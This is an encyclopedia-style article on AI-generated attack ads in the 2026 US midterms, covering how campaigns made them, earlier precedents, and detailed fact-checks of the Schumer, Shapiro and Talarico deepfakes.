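# AI-generated attack ads in the 2026 US midterm campaigns

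## What an AI-generated attack ad is and how campaigns came to use them

An AI-generated attack ad is a political ad that aims to lower voters' opinion of an opponent and contains images, video or audio made with generative AI. Candidates and outside groups first ran such ads on a large scale before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, which filled every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and 36 governorships. Many of the ads showed a real politician saying or doing something that never happened. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in 2024. By October 11, 2026, its count had reached $137 million, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

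### Terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, drawing on patterns in very large sets of training data. An AI-generated ad is a political ad with pictures, video or sound wholly or partly created or altered using such software. "Deepfake" is a narrower term for realistic synthetic video, images or audio of a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025), a study written for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) about the 2024 campaigns, defines both terms similarly.

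Some AI-generated ads contain no deepfakes. One 2026 ad in Kentucky featured an elephant with hair like Donald Trump's, which no one would mistake for real footage. Campaigns can also deceive viewers without AI. Researchers call real footage edited misleadingly with ordinary tools a "cheap fake," and campaigns were cutting opponents' sentences short long before they could synthesize a voice.

An AI disclaimer is a written or spoken notice in the ad that its makers used AI. It is separate from any label that a platform such as YouTube adds beside the video.

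### How campaigns make such an ad, and what it costs

Making an attack ad begins with a script. If the ad will show a synthetic politician speaking, the writer either takes the words from the politician's record, such as an interview or an old social media post, or invents them.

Next, the ad maker creates the politician's likeness. Politicians are easy subjects because so many photographs and so much footage of them exist. The ad maker gives one or more pictures to a video generator, which produces footage of a person with that face. For the voice, a cloning service builds a synthetic copy from a sample of recorded speech, and the copy reads out whatever the user types. In NPR's *How real is the threat of AI deepfakes in the 2024 election?* (2023), Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, put the price of such a service at $5 a month.

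Lip-sync software then redraws the lower part of the face frame by frame so that the lips form the right shape for each syllable. Poor matching used to give fakes away. According to WRAL's *Can you spot a fake?* (2023), fact-checkers caught several because the audio did not fit the speaker's mouth or expression. Garbled lettering on signs in the background was another giveaway.

Video generators have since merged several of these steps. Veo 3, which Google released in May 2025, produces picture, dialogue and sound effects together from a written description, and OpenAI's Sora 2 followed that autumn. The same tools also generate streets, crowds and studio sets. An editor then combines the synthetic clips, often with real news footage, and adds narration, music, the sponsor's name and any AI disclaimer.

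The savings are largest where a filmed ad would need actors and a set. In Campaigns & Elections' *‘A Parody Tool’*, the Republican ad firm FP1 Strategies described a 30-second spot it made for a super PAC in the race for governor of South Carolina. The ad was a mock game show, "Name That Nancy", whose contestants had to guess whether a quotation came from the Republican Nancy Mace or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. AI generated the studio, the audience and the contestants. The firm finished in a day, without a weeklong shoot, and the client paid only the production fee. An official of the American Association of Political Consultants told NOTUS (2025), a Washington news outlet, that AI appealed to small campaigns that lacked "a $200,000 production budget".

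These figures come from people with a stake in the tools, and none covers every cost. A claim that a video cost nothing, for example, leaves out staff time and software subscriptions. Still, it is hard to dispute that costs have fallen. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) cites Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who said that such fabrications once required "a full movie studio" and that few candidates would have gone to the trouble.

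Showing an ad to voters often costs far more than making it. The Wesleyan spending figures come from AdImpact, a commercial firm that estimates what sponsors paid to air their ads, so they don't include the price of the AI work.

### Five kinds of ad

The ads of 2025 and 2026 differ in what the AI invented. The examples of the first four kinds below come from Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* and Tuquero's article, and the last comes from Mediaite's *Democrat’s AI Campaign Ad Mocks GOP Rival for Taking Policy ‘Prompts’*.

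- A fake candidate speaks the real person's past words: a synthetic James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, reads out posts that Talarico once wrote on X.
- A fake candidate speaks invented words: another synthetic Talarico, in a dress, sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children.
- A real person appears in an invented scene: Rick Jackson, a Republican running for governor of Georgia, shovels money into a furnace in a rival's ad.
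- A real person appears with invented companions: Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, holds hands with the Democrats Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.
- A wholly invented character delivers the attack: AI-made people mock Representative Young Kim, a California Republican, as being "as fake" as they are.

A single ad can fit more than one of these categories. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that the fake Talarico who reads real posts also murmurs "So true. So true" between them. Talarico never wrote that commentary. Inventing companions for a candidate differs from inventing speech because the picture alone suggests an alliance, even if every sentence in the ad is true. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quoted a New York Times finding that Republican sponsors used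 AI to place opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton and Ocasio-Cortez.

A viewer who sees a man feeding banknotes into a furnace knows it is a joke, but a politician talking in a Senate corridor looks like news footage. Trent Wisecup, FP1's creative director, defended AI as a "parody tool", arguing that the audience should be in on the joke. That defense applies well to the game show but much less well to a realistic video of a politician talking.

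### Who pays and where the ads run

Three kinds of sponsor pay for most US campaign ads. A candidate's own committee can raise only a limited amount from each donor. A party committee supports the party's candidates; the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), for example, works to elect Republicans to the Senate. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Nonprofit groups also buy political ads. When an outside sponsor runs a fake, the candidate who benefits has some distance from it because they did not commission it.

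A broadcast television ad reaches everyone watching a station in a given area. Streaming services and social media let a sponsor choose narrower audiences, but television production was too slow and expensive for most campaigns to make a separate ad for each one. An industry article, Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad*, argues that AI removes that obstacle. On social media, a sponsor can pay for placement or post the video and hope people share it.

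A free post can reach more people than a paid ad, and sponsors have benefited from the distinction between the two. When reporters asked about fake pictures that Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had posted in 2023, a person familiar with the operation replied, "This was not an ad, it was a social media post."

### Precedents, 2022 to 2024

Campaign ads used artificial images of candidates mouthing their published remarks before the current tools existed. In 2022, a television ad attacked Bo Hines, a Republican congressional candidate in North Carolina, by showing such an image repeating what he had told a newspaper reporter. WRAL reported that Hines did not dispute the remarks but that his campaign called the portrayal "defamatory". He won the primary and narrowly lost the general election.

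AI-generated attack ads reached national politics in 2023. On April 25, the day President Joe Biden announced his re-election campaign, the Republican National Committee responded with a 30-second video of an imagined second term. It showed China invading Taiwan, shuttered storefronts, migrants crossing a river and troops outside San Francisco. Small white text read "Built entirely with AI imagery". The Council on Foreign Relations called it the first national campaign ad made entirely of AI-generated images.

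Ad makers were not very impressed. One Republican insider, speaking anonymously, told the Press Herald (2023) that real footage would have been stronger, another replied with a face-palm emoji, and Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the committee could have made the ad without AI. The scenes were plainly hypothetical, and the video did not use AI to show Biden committing an invented act.

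In June 2023 the DeSantis campaign posted a video attacking Trump, then DeSantis's rival for the Republican nomination, for his supposed closeness to Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. The video included a collage of six pictures of the two men. Three were real, but the other three, which showed Trump hugging Fauci, appeared to be AI fakes, as the news agency AFP first pointed out. Farid told NPR, in *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023), that mixing them was "particularly sneaky" because the real pictures made the others more believable. J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, called the smear "completely unacceptable". The month before, Trump had posted a video with fake voices of DeSantis, Elon Musk and Satan, among others.

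A month later Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting DeSantis, ran a television ad in Iowa that used an AI imitation of Trump's voice to criticize the state's governor. Trump had written the words on social media but had not spoken them. Within four months, a candidate's campaign, a party committee and a super PAC had all tried AI in attacks, and two of the five kinds of ad, real words in a fake voice and invented companionship, were already in use.

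The best-known fake of 2024 was a phone call that thousands of Democratic voters received two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on January 23. A voice like Biden's used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and, according to prosecutors, suggested that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organizing the call. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the New Orleans street magician who made the recording for him said it took 20 minutes and cost $1.

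The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, fined Kramer $6 million under a law against false caller ID (FCC, *Forfeiture Order*, 2024). But a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025 (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025).

### Why 2024 was quiet

The flood of such fakes that many experts had expected before the 2024 presidential election did not come. In a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero found plenty of viral falsehoods about voting, immigrants and hurricane relief, but most of them relied on plain text, staged video or real pictures taken out of context. Paul Barrett of New York University said that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters." Most of the political deepfakes in a database kept by Purdue University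 researchers were satire.

Observers disagreed about why. NOTUS reported that the tools could not yet produce realistic content and that few operatives had taken them up. Others credited deliberate barriers, such as OpenAI's ban on using its services for political campaigns, Meta's requirement that advertisers disclose AI, and laws passed in many states. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives more weight to the difficulty of changing votes through mass persuasion, whatever the technology. Better tools and weaker rules would remove the first two obstacles but not the third, so a boom in AI-generated ads would not by itself prove the paper wrong.

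Campaigns also restrained themselves. Jackson and Harper interviewed 20 people, including consultants from both parties and sellers of political AI tools, between October and December 2024, and noted that most misuse that year had not come from campaigns. Tim Harper later told Route Fifty that the main reason was that staff and consultants believed voters would punish a candidate who made deepfakes (*AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025). Twenty interviews cannot measure how widespread that belief was, and consultants have reason to describe their own conduct favorably. But the account fits what ad firms were saying before the election. Pia Carusone of the consulting firm SKDK told WRAL in 2023 that her company would not make anything like the Trump and Fauci pictures.

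The norm deters people only while they expect a penalty for breaking it. By late 2025 Harper thought it was "crumbling". He pointed to the AI videos that Trump and the White House had posted to mock opponents and protesters, which only some people condemned. CDT (2025) warned that the norms were weakening just as image generation and voice cloning improved.

Candidates in that autumn's elections had also begun to experiment with AI. John Reid, the losing Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to debate him in person. Andrew Cuomo's unsuccessful campaign for mayor of New York posted and then deleted a deepfake ad that attacked his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, with racist stereotypes.

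### The Schumer ad

On October 17, 2025, the 17th day of a federal government shutdown, the NRSC posted a 30-second video on X and YouTube. In it, a grinning Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, stands in what looks like a Senate hallway and says, "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said those words to a reporter from a political newsletter, but not on camera. The NRSC used AI to generate his image and voice.

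The rest of the ad is conventional. In the transcript the NRSC published with it, a narrator accuses Schumer of treating people's livelihoods as "just a game", and the synthetic Schumer repeats the line. Real clips then show reporters and Republican officials describing military families waiting in line, control towers shutting down and food aid lapsing. The narrator closes by saying that Democrats love the shutdown.

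The line came from Punchbowl News' *Why Schumer thinks Dems have momentum*, published on October 9. Schumer went on to explain that Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care, while Republicans had expected them to "submit in a day or two." The Washington Times (2025) noted that his full comments were about the contest over messaging and policy, not the shutdown's effects on people. Schumer did sound pleased with his party's position, and in the same interview he called the shutdown "a hard fight". The ad omits his explanation, which an editor could also have done in a printed caption, and adds a smirk that does not appear in any record of the interview.

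The NRSC defended the ad by saying the quotation was accurate. "These are Chuck Schumer's own words," its communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, told NPR, adding that the video let voters "see and hear" his pride in the shutdown (*A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI*, 2025). The committee also pointed to its AI disclaimer, and YouTube showed another label for altered or synthetic content. Rodriguez responded to critics on X: "AI is here and not going anywhere. Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose."

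Farid replied that the NRSC could have laid the quotation over a photograph of Schumer, as ad makers often do. He also found the disclaimer, small transparent lettering in the bottom right corner, hard to notice for people scrolling through their feeds. His point about the photograph is the stronger argument, because if a captioned photograph would have informed voters equally well, the video added only an invented face and delivery. KEYT's March 2026 report on the ad with Talarico's old posts quoted a critic who made the same point, saying that seeing the candidate read them "lands differently".

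Unease extended beyond Democrats. A reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon wrote of "the doorstep of a terrifying new world", and one at the Washington Examiner said he had not before seen the NRSC fake a video of an opponent.

Senators disagreed about what was acceptable when NOTUS asked them about the video or about AI in campaigns generally. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that AI should not put words in anyone's mouth. Josh Hawley, a Republican co-sponsor of a bill against deceptive AI in political ads, called the video "kind of on the border" and thought its status might depend on whether it counted as parody. Susan Collins, another Republican co-sponsor, said she might accept it if the quotation was accurate and the video was labeled. Kevin Cramer, also a Republican, was comfortable with AI when it was obviously fake and meant to be funny. The video does not easily meet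 that standard, since it shows a lifelike Schumer in a Senate hallway. Kight and Gold noted in *Axios Hill Leaders* that no law banned what the NRSC had done.

The video was a success by the NRSC's own measure. The committee's earlier AI ads, including a music video and an attack on Janet Mills, the governor of Maine and a Senate candidate, had drawn a few thousand views each, according to NOTUS. The Schumer video had almost 500,000 views on X by that Friday afternoon and more than 1.7 million within about a week, and the NRSC put the cost at "$0". Some of that audience surely came for the controversy, and views on X are weak evidence of votes. Still, campaigns worried about a backlash could now see that it also brought attention.

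Republican consultants were more accepting of AI-made ads than Democratic ones. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a survey of campaign consultants in which 68 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats considered it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI if the public was told. Without disclosure, the figures fell to 20 and 11 percent. Larry Huynh, a Democratic strategist, told Axios for *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that he saw much more skepticism about AI in his own party. But when asked about the Schumer video, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona said Democrats should "absolutely" use AI if their opponents did. By February 2026, candidates in the Texas primaries were using AI to mock opponents and dramatize their attacks, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

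## Pennsylvania governor: the AI-generated Josh Shapiro and the "big, beautiful data centers"

In October 2026 Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, released an ad featuring an AI-generated version of Josh Shapiro, the Democratic incumbent. The fake Shapiro talks about taxes, abortion and data centers, the warehouses full of computers that run AI and other online services. Garrity's campaign invented a confession for Shapiro, whereas the NRSC's AI-generated Schumer had, a year earlier, repeated a sentence the real Schumer had spoken.

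Garrity, the state treasurer, entered the race as her party's best hope. She won her office in 2020 by beating an incumbent Democrat, and won re-election in 2024 with a record number of votes for a statewide campaign in Pennsylvania. One party delegate called her "the only one who can beat Josh Shapiro", according to WHYY's *What happened to the GOP’s hopes for Pa. governor candidate Stacy Garrity?* (2026).

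Garrity had less money than Shapiro. He entered the summer with $36 million and raised another $13.3 million by mid-September, according to campaign disclosures cited in *Have you seen a Garrity ad?* (Wolfson, 2026). Shapiro had spent $13.5 million on television ads and Garrity $204,000. Including digital ads, he had outspent her 43 to 1, so most Pennsylvanians had heard far more from his campaign than from hers before the AI ad came out.

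### The ad's wording

*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026), an Axios survey of AI-generated ads, described Garrity's ad as new on October 19 and quoted its passage on data centers. "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers," the synthetic Shapiro says. He adds that he "fast-tracked data centers right here in PA" and did so "right after they handed me $5 million in political contributions."

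Solender attributes the whole passage to the fake Shapiro. The grammar of the second sentence supports this, since it makes sense only if Shapiro is speaking. A narrator could have read the first sentence as written, but the joke would be weaker because it depends on Shapiro praising the technology used to attack him.

"Big, beautiful" is a favorite phrase of Donald Trump's, best known from the name of his 2025 tax and spending law. The phrase is odd coming from a Democrat, which probably helped viewers recognize the speech as a joke. Shapiro's own ads were meanwhile trying to tie Garrity to Trump.

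In an ordinary attack ad, a narrator makes the accusation and viewers know that it comes from the other side. Here an AI-generated Shapiro accuses himself, beginning with "Fact is". The campaign wanted viewers to believe the accusation, even though few would believe that a governor had bought airtime to admit to trading permits for donations. The ad maker Trent Wisecup defended his mock game show as parody, but that defense fits the fake Shapiro's manner much better than it fits a claim about a specific sum of money.

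Solender says the ad also covers taxes and abortion but quotes nothing from those parts. The candidates had recently argued about the cost of living and health care in person, at their October 7 debate. Shapiro defended his record while Garrity tried to set herself apart on spending and education, according to Caruso and Huangpu (2026), in *PA governor candidates Shapiro, Garrity debate affordability, healthcare*.

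### How data centers became an attack line

Both candidates had welcomed data centers before voters turned against the facilities. According to Spotlight PA's *Data center politics take over PA midterms* (2026), Shapiro pushed to speed up data center permits and praised a $20 billion Amazon project. In 2025 he visited Falls Township, in the Philadelphia suburbs, where Amazon was building one of its campuses.

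Garrity was just as enthusiastic. She had written that such development would bring "historic investment" and "thousands of jobs", according to the central Pennsylvania public broadcaster WITF (2026). As late as January 12, 2026, she told a press club lunch in Harrisburg that the state's rural communities would be good places to build data centers, a speech covered in WPSU's *‘A lot of areas’ in rural Pa. could house data centers* (2026).

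Public opinion then soured on data centers, and by late August opposition to them seemed to be uniting voters who disagreed about much else, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (2026). An NPR analysis of AdImpact data, carried in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), found that candidates and outside groups across the country had spent more than $45 million since January on ads mentioning data centers.

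Spotlight PA found that candidates were also taking positions on data centers in at least 20 competitive Pennsylvania legislative races. Developers had proposed dozens of them in one state Senate district around Scranton, including six campuses in the borough of Archbald.

Some of the legislative ads were as harsh as Garrity's but did not use an AI-generated opponent. One accused Chris Thomas, a Democratic candidate for the state Senate, of being "bankrolled" by "data center insiders". It relied on disclosure forms showing that an engineering firm had paid Thomas for consulting. The firm had advised on an Amazon proposal, but the forms did not describe Thomas's work for the firm, and his campaign said he had worked there years after that project. A progressive-aligned group ran a data center ad attacking his opponent, Senator Tracy Pennycuick, for backing faster permits.

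*Where Shapiro and Garrity stand on Pennsylvania data centers* (Huangpu, 2026) found that both candidates for governor had tempered their enthusiasm by the summer. Garrity called for a complete pause on new projects until the state had dealt with local concerns. Shapiro wanted "strict guardrails" to protect communities, electricity customers and the environment.

Garrity and Shapiro accused each other of changing sides on data centers, and both charges had some truth in them. In June, Garrity said Shapiro had been "the biggest cheerleader of data center development in Pennsylvania until he wasn't," as quoted in LevittownNow's *Stacy Garrity & Josh Shapiro Accuse Each Other Of Flip-Flopping* (2026). Shapiro's spokesperson, Manuel Bonder, answered that Garrity had a long record of supporting "completely unregulated" development and could not be trusted.

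The argument soon moved to television, with both campaigns releasing ads on the same Friday in July. Shapiro's ad called Garrity "100% MAGA", and Garrity's accused him of selling the state out to data center developers (City & State PA, 2026). The central accusation of the October ad was therefore at least three months old, though using AI to deliver it was new.

Shapiro's side attacked Garrity on the same issue with an ad that used clips of her speaking. T&D World's *PA Governor’s Race is Latest to Heat Up Over Data Center Policy* reports that the ad called her "Pennsylvania's #1 fan of data centers." In one clip, she pointed to the state's 48 rural counties as places to build, much as she had in January. In another, she said the state would need at least twice as much electricity.

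A viewer who doubted the Shapiro ad could look for the original remarks and hear them in full, but there is no original recording of the speech in Garrity's ad.

On August 18, Shapiro issued an executive order that made it harder to build data centers. It removed data centers from the state's fast-track permitting program and made future projects ineligible. The order was tougher than the proposals he made in May, which the state Senate had not acted on, according to Axios' *The stakes of Josh Shapiro's data center pivot* (2026).

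Fortune (2026) reported that, to qualify for a valuable tax exemption, developers would also have to plan to pay the full cost of their electricity and show how they would limit water use. They would need local approval before seeking state approval. Shapiro called these the "strictest guardrails in the nation", though he did not order the halt to permits that Garrity wanted.

Shapiro could point to the order when responding to angry voters, but Garrity could also cite it as further evidence that he had reversed his position. If he really thought developers were greedy and predatory, she asked that month, "then why is he pocketing their money?" Bonder again responded by pointing to her past support for the industry (City & State PA, 2026). Two months later, Garrity's campaign used an AI-generated Shapiro to answer her question.

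### Checking the claims

The first claim in the passage, that AI created the ad, is true. Crediting data centers is also fair in a general sense. Commercial video generators run on the kind of computers that data centers house, so Garrity's campaign was using the industry it was attacking.

The claim that Shapiro fast-tracked data centers is also well supported. Axios reported that they had been in the state's fast-track program before the August order, and Fortune wrote that his administration would "no longer" put them at the head of the line. By October the policy had been gone for two months, so the ad's past tense is accurate, but the quoted passage doesn't mention that Shapiro had reversed the policy or that Garrity had also promoted data centers.

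Garrity had been saying since at least August that Shapiro took developers' money. Solender reports the $5 million figure only as something the campaign had the fake Shapiro say, and does not trace it to particular donors. Pennsylvania, unlike the federal government, does not limit what an individual may give a candidate, so the amount is possible. Whether it is correct depends on who counts as "they". A total limited to companies that build data centers could be much smaller than one that included their investors, contractors and executives, or technology firms with many other interests in the state.

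"Right after" is also a claim about timing, and testing it would require the dates of each donation and each decision to speed up a permit. Even if the money came first, that would not prove that donors had bought the policy. Many governors of both parties courted data centers for the investment and jobs, and Garrity, who could not grant permits as treasurer, had made the same economic case herself.

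Garrity could have used Shapiro's public praise for the Amazon project to show, without AI, that he had supported data centers. But no real footage could show him saying that he did it in return for contributions, which is the claim in the passage with the least evidence.

### An admission of AI as part of the joke

The opening line is both an insult and an AI disclaimer. Garrity's campaign had its fake Shapiro announce the use of AI aloud, while the NRSC had labeled its Schumer video in small transparent letters in a corner. Pennsylvania had no law on AI in election ads, so state AI rules did not require the line.

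Viewers learn from the admission that AI made the ad, but they still have to work out which statements are invented and which the campaign is presenting as fact, as they would with a small-print notice. Because the admission comes from Shapiro's double rather than the sponsor, it also sounds like part of the act. An inattentive viewer could think Shapiro had used AI to make his own ad.

Garrity campaign spokesperson Matt Beynon had already told Huangpu in March 2026, in *Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks*, that the campaign's policy was not to produce anything "misleading the viewer to believe something is real when it is not." The campaign can reasonably argue that the spoken admission made the October ad meet this standard, at least in its picture and voice. The policy does not address whether the words given to an opponent are accurate.

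### Earlier AI images of Shapiro

Beynon was defending an image the campaign had posted in the fall of 2025. It shows Shapiro in front of the Hollywood sign, holding a placard that reads "Newsom Shapiro 2028", a reference to California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. Beynon called it a parody of Shapiro's supposed presidential ambitions and "clearly not a real photo of the Governor." Bonder called the image "yet another example of the Garrity campaign's tenuous grasp on reality," but did not say whether Shapiro's campaign had its own AI policy.

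Garrity posted another image in October 2025, this one about the state budget, which was months late. WPSU (2025) described a cartoon-style Shapiro in his usual blue suit and black-framed glasses, holding a clipboard with two tasks: "get a budget done," marked with a red X, and "book another out of state fundraiser," marked with a green check. Shapiro had attended fundraisers in New Jersey and Massachusetts during the delay. The drawing style and a nearly illegible letter on a sign behind him made the image hard to mistake for a photograph.

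Doug Mastriano, the Republican state senator who lost to Shapiro in the 2022 election for governor, attacked him over the budget too. In 2025 he posted a series of mock magazine covers of Shapiro. Mastriano did not confirm that he had used AI, but Huangpu noted telltale signs such as indecipherable words.

These still images mocked things Shapiro had done or was widely thought to want. Garrity's campaign had also tried video, with a 90-second spot that resembled a trailer for a streaming series, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stacy Garrity’s campaign releases new ominous ad targeting Josh Shapiro*. In it, a mysterious woman moved through a dark version of Pennsylvania, looking through documents and digital files, while the campaign hinted that it had enough damaging information about Shapiro to beat him.

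In March, Huangpu wrote that Pennsylvania candidates using AI "aren't making deepfakes", though experts worried that they would. Seven months later, a candidate for governor had moved from using a cartoon with a clipboard to using a talking, AI-generated Shapiro who confessed to trading favors.

### Reactions and the state of the race

Bonder dismissed the October ad to Axios as "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit." The reply quoted in Solender's article does not address the ad's most serious claim, about the $5 million and the permits. That may have been sensible campaigning, since a detailed rebuttal would have repeated the accusation and drawn attention back to Shapiro's earlier support for data centers.

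News coverage extended the ad's audience beyond what Garrity could afford to reach with airtime. AdImpact posted a copy on X, which Solender linked to in his national survey, and by October 21 the CBS station in Pittsburgh had covered it. CBS News' *AI-generated political ads have appeared in Pennsylvania* (2026) also asked in its headline whether such ads were allowed. The free attention was valuable to a campaign with so little money, even when the story was about the use of AI rather than the charge against Shapiro.

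Garrity still trailed Shapiro by 53 percent to 40 in a Quinnipiac University poll in July. On October 23, WHYY reported that she was behind by double digits in the most recent polls and might be hurting other Republicans on the ballot. The political scientist Chris Borick told the station that none of her early advantages seemed to have mattered. The ad had been out for only a few days, so those polls were not much of a test of its effect.

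## Texas Senate: from a dancing John Cornyn to a fake James Talarico

Stacy Garrity released her fake Shapiro about two weeks before the election, but candidates for the US Senate in Texas had been attacking each other with AI since January. Republicans first used it on one another. After the March primary, they focused on the Democratic nominee, James Talarico, a state representative and Presbyterian seminarian who often explains his politics through the Bible.

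### The primary

Senator John Cornyn was seeking a fifth term against two Republican challengers, state attorney general Ken Paxton and Representative Wesley Hunt, who was third in the polls. RedState's *Shots Fired* (2026) covered Paxton's first campaign video on January 16. The video showed Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman from Dallas who was running for the same seat.

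The ad lasts 39 seconds, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Dallas Observer described the grinning pair two-stepping in cowboy boots at a honky-tonk, swing dancing in the Senate and waltzing in front of the Capitol. "Publicly, they're opponents," a narrator says. "Privately, they're perfectly in step." Small text at the end discloses the use of AI and describes the ad as "satire that does not represent real events."

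Paxton's campaign made up the dancing, but Cornyn and Crockett had been friendly. Cornyn called Crockett "very approachable" in a 2024 newspaper profile. When Paxton posted the ad, he added that Cornyn had called her his "dance partner" and that she had called him her "best partner" in the Senate. Crockett's campaign defended the partnership, saying that she had worked across party lines on opioids, fentanyl deaths and hunger.

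Few viewers could have mistaken the dance for news footage. The Texas Tribune pointed out the stiff movements and the faceless people in the background. But Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the paper that people scrolling quickly often mistake parody for the real thing, and that its makers are too often happy when they do.

Cornyn's campaign used AI too. On January 21 it posted a video of Hunt as a "show dog", with fake scenes of him holding a Pomeranian and no AI disclaimer. Hunt told the Daily Caller News Foundation that he found most of the AI ads "pretty entertaining" and encouraged Cornyn to use more AI because "it makes him look younger."

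In March, Cornyn answered Paxton's dance ad with an AI-generated Paxton driving a convertible beside women labeled "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2". The car ride was obviously staged, but Paxton's wife had accused him of adultery in her divorce filing the year before. The video also showed Paxton taking donations from Nate Paul, a convicted felon, and the Deseret News found no disclosure on it. FOX 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad* reported that Cornyn also used the adultery allegation in a song parody.

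On the Democratic side, Crockett shared a cartoonish AI video in December 2025, made by the parody channel Diaper Diplomacy, in which she appears as a baby and accuses a baby Trump of rigging Texas elections. Her February 8 ad promoted her candidacy and ended with her standing in an enormous crowd. Google's Gemini chatbot identified the image as made with Google's AI, but such tools make mistakes. Crockett's campaign said that "hundreds of hours of real craft" had gone into the ad and did not address whether the crowd was AI-generated.

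Cornyn's campaign had already depicted Talarico as "Taxula", a vampire in a suit clutching a tax bill, in a series that also portrayed two other Texas Democrats, Beto O'Rourke and Colin Allred, as monsters.

Talarico beat Crockett in the March primary. Cornyn and Paxton went to a runoff, which Paxton won on May 26 with Trump's endorsement.

### March: Talarico reads his old posts

On March 11, about a week after Talarico won his nomination, the NRSC released a video in which an AI-generated Talarico talks to the camera for more than a minute and reads his old social media posts. The committee's fake Chuck Schumer, released the previous October, had spoken only one sentence that the real Schumer had said.

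The 85-second ad ran online. Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert, called it "hyper-realistic" apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture, according to Dale's CNN report, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* noted that the text of each post appears over Talarico's mouth as he reads. This lets viewers follow the quotation and hides the lips, which are among the hardest parts of a face to fake.

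Readers can use the transcript that the NRSC published with the ad to separate Talarico's real words from the additions. The fake Talarico reads from posts about white men and terrorism, pronouns on his office's business cards, God and trans children, his exposure to diversity while growing up, and a Planned Parenthood march he attended as a teenager in 2004. All the posts were at least several years old. Between the readings, he makes six remarks that Talarico never posted, including "Oh I love this one too!", "Oh this one is touching" and "Should have been a preacher."

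Those remarks make the fake Talarico seem delighted with everything he quotes. The real Talarico told The New York Times after the primary that he stood by the principles but "probably would have said them differently," according to a Texas Tribune (2026) article that traced the quotations to their origins.

The most misleading edit, reducing "radicalized white men" to "white men", did not need AI. Talarico had posted that "radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country" in response to three mass shootings that had targeted Black, Latino and Asian Americans. He linked to a news story about a Department of Homeland Security report from Trump's first term, which had found white supremacist extremists to be the deadliest domestic terror threat. In the ad, a second voice repeats only "White men". The NRSC's press release also dropped "radicalized", describing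 the post as "calling white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat to our country."

In the release, a spokeswoman also accused Talarico of "advocating for open borders," but none of the posts in the ad mentions the border.

The ad's disclaimer, "AI GENERATED," appears in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start, continues in smaller and fainter type while the fake Talarico speaks, and returns in darker type for the last five seconds. Farid, a deepfake expert, did not notice it when he first watched, and the Deseret News reported that the ad had no disclosure. The label is therefore unlikely to help someone watching on a phone.

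A person familiar with the NRSC's thinking defended the ad to Dale, saying "all we have done is visualize" Talarico's real words, but had no comment on the words the committee had added.

### June: "My Favorite Things"

On June 9 Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group aligned with Trump, announced a six-figure ad buy in Texas, according to FiftyPlusOne (2026). The ad shows an AI-generated Talarico wearing a dress and singing a version of "My Favorite Things". Particle.news' *AI Deepfake Ad Targets James Talarico in Six‑Figure Texas Buy* lists it as 15 seconds long. The Advocate, an LGBTQ magazine, reported that the ad never discloses to viewers that he is AI-generated.

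Talarico never sang the song, and its main charge is false. The fake Talarico lists "changing the gender of all your offspring" among his favorite things. But when Tuquero checked the group's claims for PolitiFact, she found that Talarico had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors in an interview published the day before the ad came out.

The idea that Talarico "loves trans children" comes from a 2023 podcast, when the host asked what he loved besides family and friends. He named the trans children who had come to the State Capitol the day before "to advocate for their humanity." He was praising the children for speaking to legislators and did not mention medical treatment in that answer.

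The singing ad was one of six that Citizens for Sanity posted within several days. In another, a disheveled Talarico preaches in the street with "God is nonbinary" on a sign around his neck, while a woman hurries three children past him. In a third, two women discuss a language called "Talarico", a joke about his saying "neighbors with a uterus" instead of "women". By June 22, the six ads had drawn about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, which measure how many times the ads appeared on a screen, not how many people watched them.

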